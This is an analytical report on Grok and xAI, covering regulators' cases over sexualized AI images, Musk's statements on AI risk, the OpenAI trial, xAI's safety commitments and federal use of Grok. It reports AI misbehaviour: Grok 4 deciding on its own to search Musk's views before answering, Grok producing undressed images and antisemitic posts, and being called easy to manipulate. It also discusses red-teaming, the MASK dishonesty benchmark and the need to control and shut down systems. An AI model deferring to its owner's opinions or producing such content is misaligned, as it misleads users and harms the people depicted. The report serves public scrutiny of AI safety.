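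Pfefferkorn was also more sympathetic to AI companies than Salvaggio. Pfefferkorn called prevention "not necessarily a slam dunk", even for a company that wants it. Many customers want lawful sexual content, and models sometimes produce explicit images that nobody requested. Platforms can block known abuse images by matching them against a database, but each AI image is new, so software has to assess it from scratch.

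The law also makes testing harder. Developers normally look for dangerous behavior by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make their own model produce harmful output. An employee who tests whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material is technically requesting it, and then possessing it if the model produces it. Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that companies and their staff fear prosecution, and they recommended legal protection for testing in good faith. The legal risk partly excuses weak testing for images of children, but it does not explain why a company would release an editing tool that undressed adults on request.

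### Regulators acting separately

Hendrix and Jahangir compiled their tracker mainly from news reports and official statements. It is most useful for showing how differently governments defined the problem. India accused X of neglecting its duties as an online intermediary, while Canada's privacy commissioner treated the images as a misuse of personal data. On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later.

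*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reported on January 26 that at least eight countries had confirmed action, each under its own laws. Online safety regulators have an international network, but it has no enforcement powers. Ofcom, a member, said that national rules and limits on sharing information shape how far the members can cooperate. When Jahangir asked regulators what they were doing together on Grok, they gave no details.

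Regulators had some influence even though they acted separately. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, and DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public anger, rather than US officials, for whatever concessions Musk made. The lack of coordination has mattered more in the slower work of establishing what X and xAI did wrong.

### The cases in late 2026

The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on the day Jahangir's article was published. This EU law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok and acted on them, and whether X submitted the required assessment before launch. It can do this without deciding who authored each image.

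The case was still undecided when Vergnolle's article appeared on December 3. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law covers Grok, either as part of X or as a system related to it, even if X claims that Grok is a separate service.

Ofcom's authority is similarly limited. It opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the UK's Online Safety Act, but in February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation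 into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists no findings on those duties so far. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January and on January 16 ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. CalMatters (2026) reported that his letter relied partly on a two-week-old state law against deepfake pornography. Bonta does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

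Oregon and Virginia sued several Musk companies on November 23, including the former xAI, which OPB says is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states argue under consumer protection law that the companies left out standard safeguards and misled the public about the ones they had, an approach DiResta and Szóka suggested in January. Part of the case therefore rests on the company's own statements, such as its "zero tolerance" policy on child exploitation, rather than on users' posts. Virginia also argues that limiting the tool to paying users merely made the images "profitable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

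Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because better detection would also increase reports.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make undressed images of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) give a reason for having both. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. They write that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, while the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the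 largest platforms. A ruling against X would not reach those sites. They also note that EU law still sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours.

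## Musk's warnings about AI and xAI's conduct

Musk was warning about AI nearly a decade before he founded xAI. Tech Policy Press's coverage of Grok is mostly about its harm to particular people and to public debate, so the evidence about his views comes largely from court reporting and his own appearances. Critics often describe a gap between his words and his company's conduct, but in the strict sense a gap is a difference between a stated commitment and a later act. Musk can believe that AI may kill everyone and still build it without breaking a promise, because a warning is not a commitment.

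### What Musk has said since 2014

At MIT in October 2014, Musk said "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" and suggested that governments should oversee the technology. The next year he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. He has often said that he did so because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist", meaning he cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. He repeated the story in court in 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

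In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had founded xAI on March 9, about two weeks before the letter came out, but did not announce it until July. The timing looks bad because a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But xAI did not break the letter's terms, since the six months were over when it released Grok-1 in November, and the model was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own tests.

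In March 2024, Musk estimated the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, and in February 2025 he put it at about 20%. He launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the day after the bot's antisemitic posts. At the launch, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

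Ars Technica's *Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future* (2026) describes a "shifting stance on AI dangers". The numbers don't show a fall in Musk's estimate of the risk, although he gave none in 2014 to compare them with. His remedy changed much more clearly, from regulation to a nonprofit laboratory, then a pause, and finally his own company. The July 2025 remark concerns his attitude, since a person can go from alarm to acceptance without thinking the danger less likely. That attitude still matters for safety, because someone who has accepted a bad outcome has less reason to pay for preventing it.

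### The trial against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission for profit. He was the first witness when the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Axios reports that, questioned by his own lawyer, he testified that nobody seeking a profit should control AI, or it would end up "killing us all". He also said the people building artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

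Musk later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He avoided explaining the difference because SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was preparing to sell shares, and securities rules limited what he could say publicly. Running a for-profit AI company contradicts Musk's stated view of safety, although he presented that view as a principle for AI developers in general and made no promise about xAI.

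OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, argued that Musk wanted to profit from AI at least as much as OpenAI did, though he did not dispute that AI is dangerous. In Axios's summary, Savitt implied that Musk's concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he raised safety objections to Musk's plan for artificial general intelligence. Both men were speaking for the side Musk was suing, and one angry exchange is weak evidence of how Musk has behaved over a long career.

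On May 18 the jury rejected the claims because Musk had sued too late. On the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations (The Decoder, 2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the result. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's concern for safety was sincere. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No appeal ruling appears to have followed.

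The trial did little to improve either side's reputation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that witnesses called Altman dishonest, and it saw the case as fresh evidence of the "outsize ambitions of the small number of billionaires" who steer AI. That concern relates more closely to Tech Policy Press's interest in concentrated power than does the question of which billionaire is more careful.

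### Truth-seeking as a theory of safety

Musk says the way to make AI safe is to make it seek the truth. He set out the idea in April 2023, when he proposed a chatbot called TruthGPT, and again when he introduced xAI that July. He reasons that an AI that tries to understand the universe will be curious about whatever is interesting in it, and that it would have a reason to keep people alive because humanity is more interesting than a world without humanity.

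Musk also argues that training a model to say what is acceptable instead of what is true teaches it to deceive, and that a powerful system that deceives is dangerous. His usual example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the mission's purpose from them.

The argument about honesty is the better of the two. Many safety researchers want honest models because people cannot correct a system that conceals what it is doing. The argument from curiosity is flawed because finding something interesting is different from treating it well. Biologists find mice interesting and kill them in experiments. A small captive population of humans might be enough for a curious AI, and an accurate picture of the world does not determine a system's goals.

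Tech Policy Press contributors also object that the owner decides what counts as true. Salvaggio's case against AI without ideology applies here too, because people at xAI choose the data and write the instructions that are supposed to make Grok truthful. Kirschenbaum argues that a company can make a model respond "in whatever way corporate interests and priorities dictate". He thinks this holds whether users tricked Grok into praising Musk or xAI trained it to. He accepts that every model is open to the same abuse, and that people can also misuse printing presses, libraries and Wikipedia.

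Soon after its launch, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion when users asked for its view on a contested subject, as Willison documented. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis. By this account, nobody at xAI had ordered the model to defer to Musk, so the owner's views can shape the answers even when the owner has not asked for it.

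The contributors' objection is weaker for questions about things like dates and calculations, where anyone can check Grok's answers regardless of what Musk believes. The objection is strongest on politics, where xAI changed Grok's instructions after Musk complained about particular answers. It shows that calling a model truth-seeking is no evidence that it is, but not that honesty is useless for safety.

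xAI has set a measurable standard of its own. Its risk management framework of August 2025 uses MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure and checks whether it will state something it does not believe. The framework requires a dishonesty rate of less than one in two. MASK is meant to tempt models into lying, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. It is still a lenient limit for a company whose founder bases AI safety on truth.

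At the trial, Savitt suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk answered that reading something racist or sexist "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". This is true of people, and a model can learn to recognize hate speech from examples without repeating it. But Musk himself asked for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, which makes sense only if Grok's training data affects its output.

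### xAI's safety commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to define the level at which it would treat severe risks as intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. The companies were to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

xAI published a draft on February 10, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. The revision appeared on August 20, more than three months after that deadline. Here there is a gap in the strict sense, because xAI named a date and missed it.

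Grok 4 is a less clear case. xAI released the model on July 9 without a safety report (also called a system card or model card), in which a developer publishes a model's test results and known risks. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen writes in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, that leading experts called xAI's approach to safety "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". Both phrases came from researchers at xAI's competitors Anthropic and OpenAI, who had a motive to criticize it but also knew what other laboratories normally publish.

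The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they carried out their commitments. Releasing Grok 4 without a safety report went against the purpose of that agreement and the practice of xAI's main competitors, but it is harder to call it a broken promise because the text did not require a report on the day of a launch.

xAI published a report on Grok 4 on August 20, six weeks after people had started using the model. It has issued reports on later models too, among them Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Public Citizen was therefore out of date when, in support of a letter against federal use of Grok, it condemned xAI's "refusal to publish basic safety cards". The group and its allies sent the first of those letters on August 28. A fair complaint would have been about lateness, which matters because a report that arrives after the launch cannot help anyone decide whether the launch is safe.

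When Savitt asked him in court about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk seemed unfamiliar with the term and replied, "Why would it be a card?" Axios explains that this is an informal name for a system card and that xAI calls its own version a model card. Musk may have been joking at the lawyer's expense, so his answer is weak evidence of what he knows about xAI's testing.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and xAI signed only the last. The company said that other parts of the code and the act were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far.

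xAI broke no promise by signing only the code's safety chapter, since it had never undertaken to sign the others. The choice fits Musk's stated priorities, because that chapter deals with the most severe risks, including loss of control over a model. In August 2024 Musk had backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, potentially including xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support is some of the best evidence that he doesn't raise the danger only to slow his rivals. But signing only one chapter let xAI avoid the code's terms on documentation and copyright, which bear most directly on what goes into Grok, although the AI Act's own rules on both still apply to xAI.

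### Grok in the federal government

In August 2025 more than 30 groups asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They cited ideological bias and a lack of safety testing, Axios (2025) reported. In their letter, which Public Citizen (2025) published, they also argued that no large language model would be ready for federal use until Congress passed strong rules, so their warning was less specific to Grok than later accounts suggest.

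Less than a month afterward, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced that agencies could get Grok for 42 cents each (GSA, 2025). The agreement runs through March 2027, according to Public Citizen's *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*.

The groups sent a second letter on October 29, and Branch (2025) made the case for it the next day in a Tech Policy Press Perspective, *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI Undermines Its Own Rules*. His argument starts from the Trump administration's order that federal AI be "truth-seeking, accurate, and ideologically neutral". Guidance from the budget office tells agencies to stop using any system that cannot meet the standard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic answers "obviously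 aren't true-seeking and accurate". Branch concludes that the government was breaking its own rules, and he asks it to suspend Grok and release any safety tests it relied on.

Kratsios's testimony strongly supports the argument because it comes from the administration that wrote the order. Branch is less convincing when he asks what will happen when "that same model" summarizes briefings for an agency. The New York Times had found more neutral answers from a business version of Grok that runs without the X bot's instructions, so the posts on X don't show how Grok would behave in a government office. Tests of the version that agencies use would show this, which is a good reason to publish them.

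In January 2026, during the outcry over sexualized images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth embraced Grok for the Pentagon, saying he wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). On February 2, the coalition sent a third letter, which quoted Musk's own description of Grok as "very dumb" (Public Citizen, 2026). Three weeks later, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available there. The Pentagon might soon need a replacement because it was in a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

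According to Public Citizen, The Wall Street Journal reported that GSA officials had called Grok overly compliant and open to manipulation before the Pentagon approved it for classified work. Musk had said almost the same thing about Grok after its July 2025 outputs. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited concerns at the National Security Agency, which had conducted a classified review (Warren, 2026). Public Citizen has since sought records from GSA and the budget office to find out whether officials raised such concerns and how those concerns were handled.

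Branch argues in Notice & Comment that the image scandal was foreseeable because the coalition had warned about Grok's safeguards months before. He notes that Musk invited users in February 2025 to "post your best unhinged NSFW Grok post". In Lawfare in February 2026, he traces the signs back to August 2024, when Grok gained image generation. The invitation and the early image tools support his argument better than the first letter because they directly concern sexual and manipulated content.

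The federal sales mainly show a mismatch between the government's rules and its purchases, since xAI had not promised to stay out of government. xAI is open to the narrower criticism that it sells Grok as truth-seeking to the government, whose rules require truth-seeking, even though the government's science adviser has said under oath that some of Grok's answers were not.

### Musk's defense and the question of control

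Musk defends xAI by arguing that others will build advanced AI whether or not he does, so he would rather take part than watch. OpenAI began from similar reasoning, as a counterweight to Google. Each new competitor adds to the pressure to move fast, so the defense works only if xAI is safer than existing developers or makes them safer. xAI missed a deadline for its safety framework and published its report on Grok 4 late, which does not suggest that it has raised the industry's standards.

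xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much the company values speed. For a podcast in May 2025, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Dara Kerr, a reporter for The Guardian, and Amber Sherman, a local activist, about the site, which xAI calls Colossus. People living nearby wanted facts about its effect on the environment as the company planned to expand. Hendrix (2026), in *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In*, recalls that xAI brought the center online "at record speed" and almost immediately faced questions about air quality, water use and transparency. Opponents demonstrated against its gas turbines. These are local harms and have no direct connection to human extinction. They do weaken the idea that Musk is a reluctant participant, because someone who joins a race only to make it safer has less need to set records in it.

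Musk's defenders can also reply that hateful or sexual outputs do not show neglect of existential risk. A company might let its chatbot offend people and still take care to stop it from helping with biological weapons. xAI's framework does focus on severe dangers of that kind. xAI also chose to offer adult content, so that content is weak evidence about whether the company can control a model when it wants to.

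Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the chatbot's failures are early signs of a flaw whose consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. The argument is most convincing for failures that xAI did not choose, such as the unauthorized change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 and the return of retired instructions that July. A company must control who can change a system, and be able to notice trouble and shut the system down, whether the danger is a racist post or a far more capable model acting against its developer's wishes. Failures are easier to notice in a chatbot that posts in public, because thousands of users can see them.
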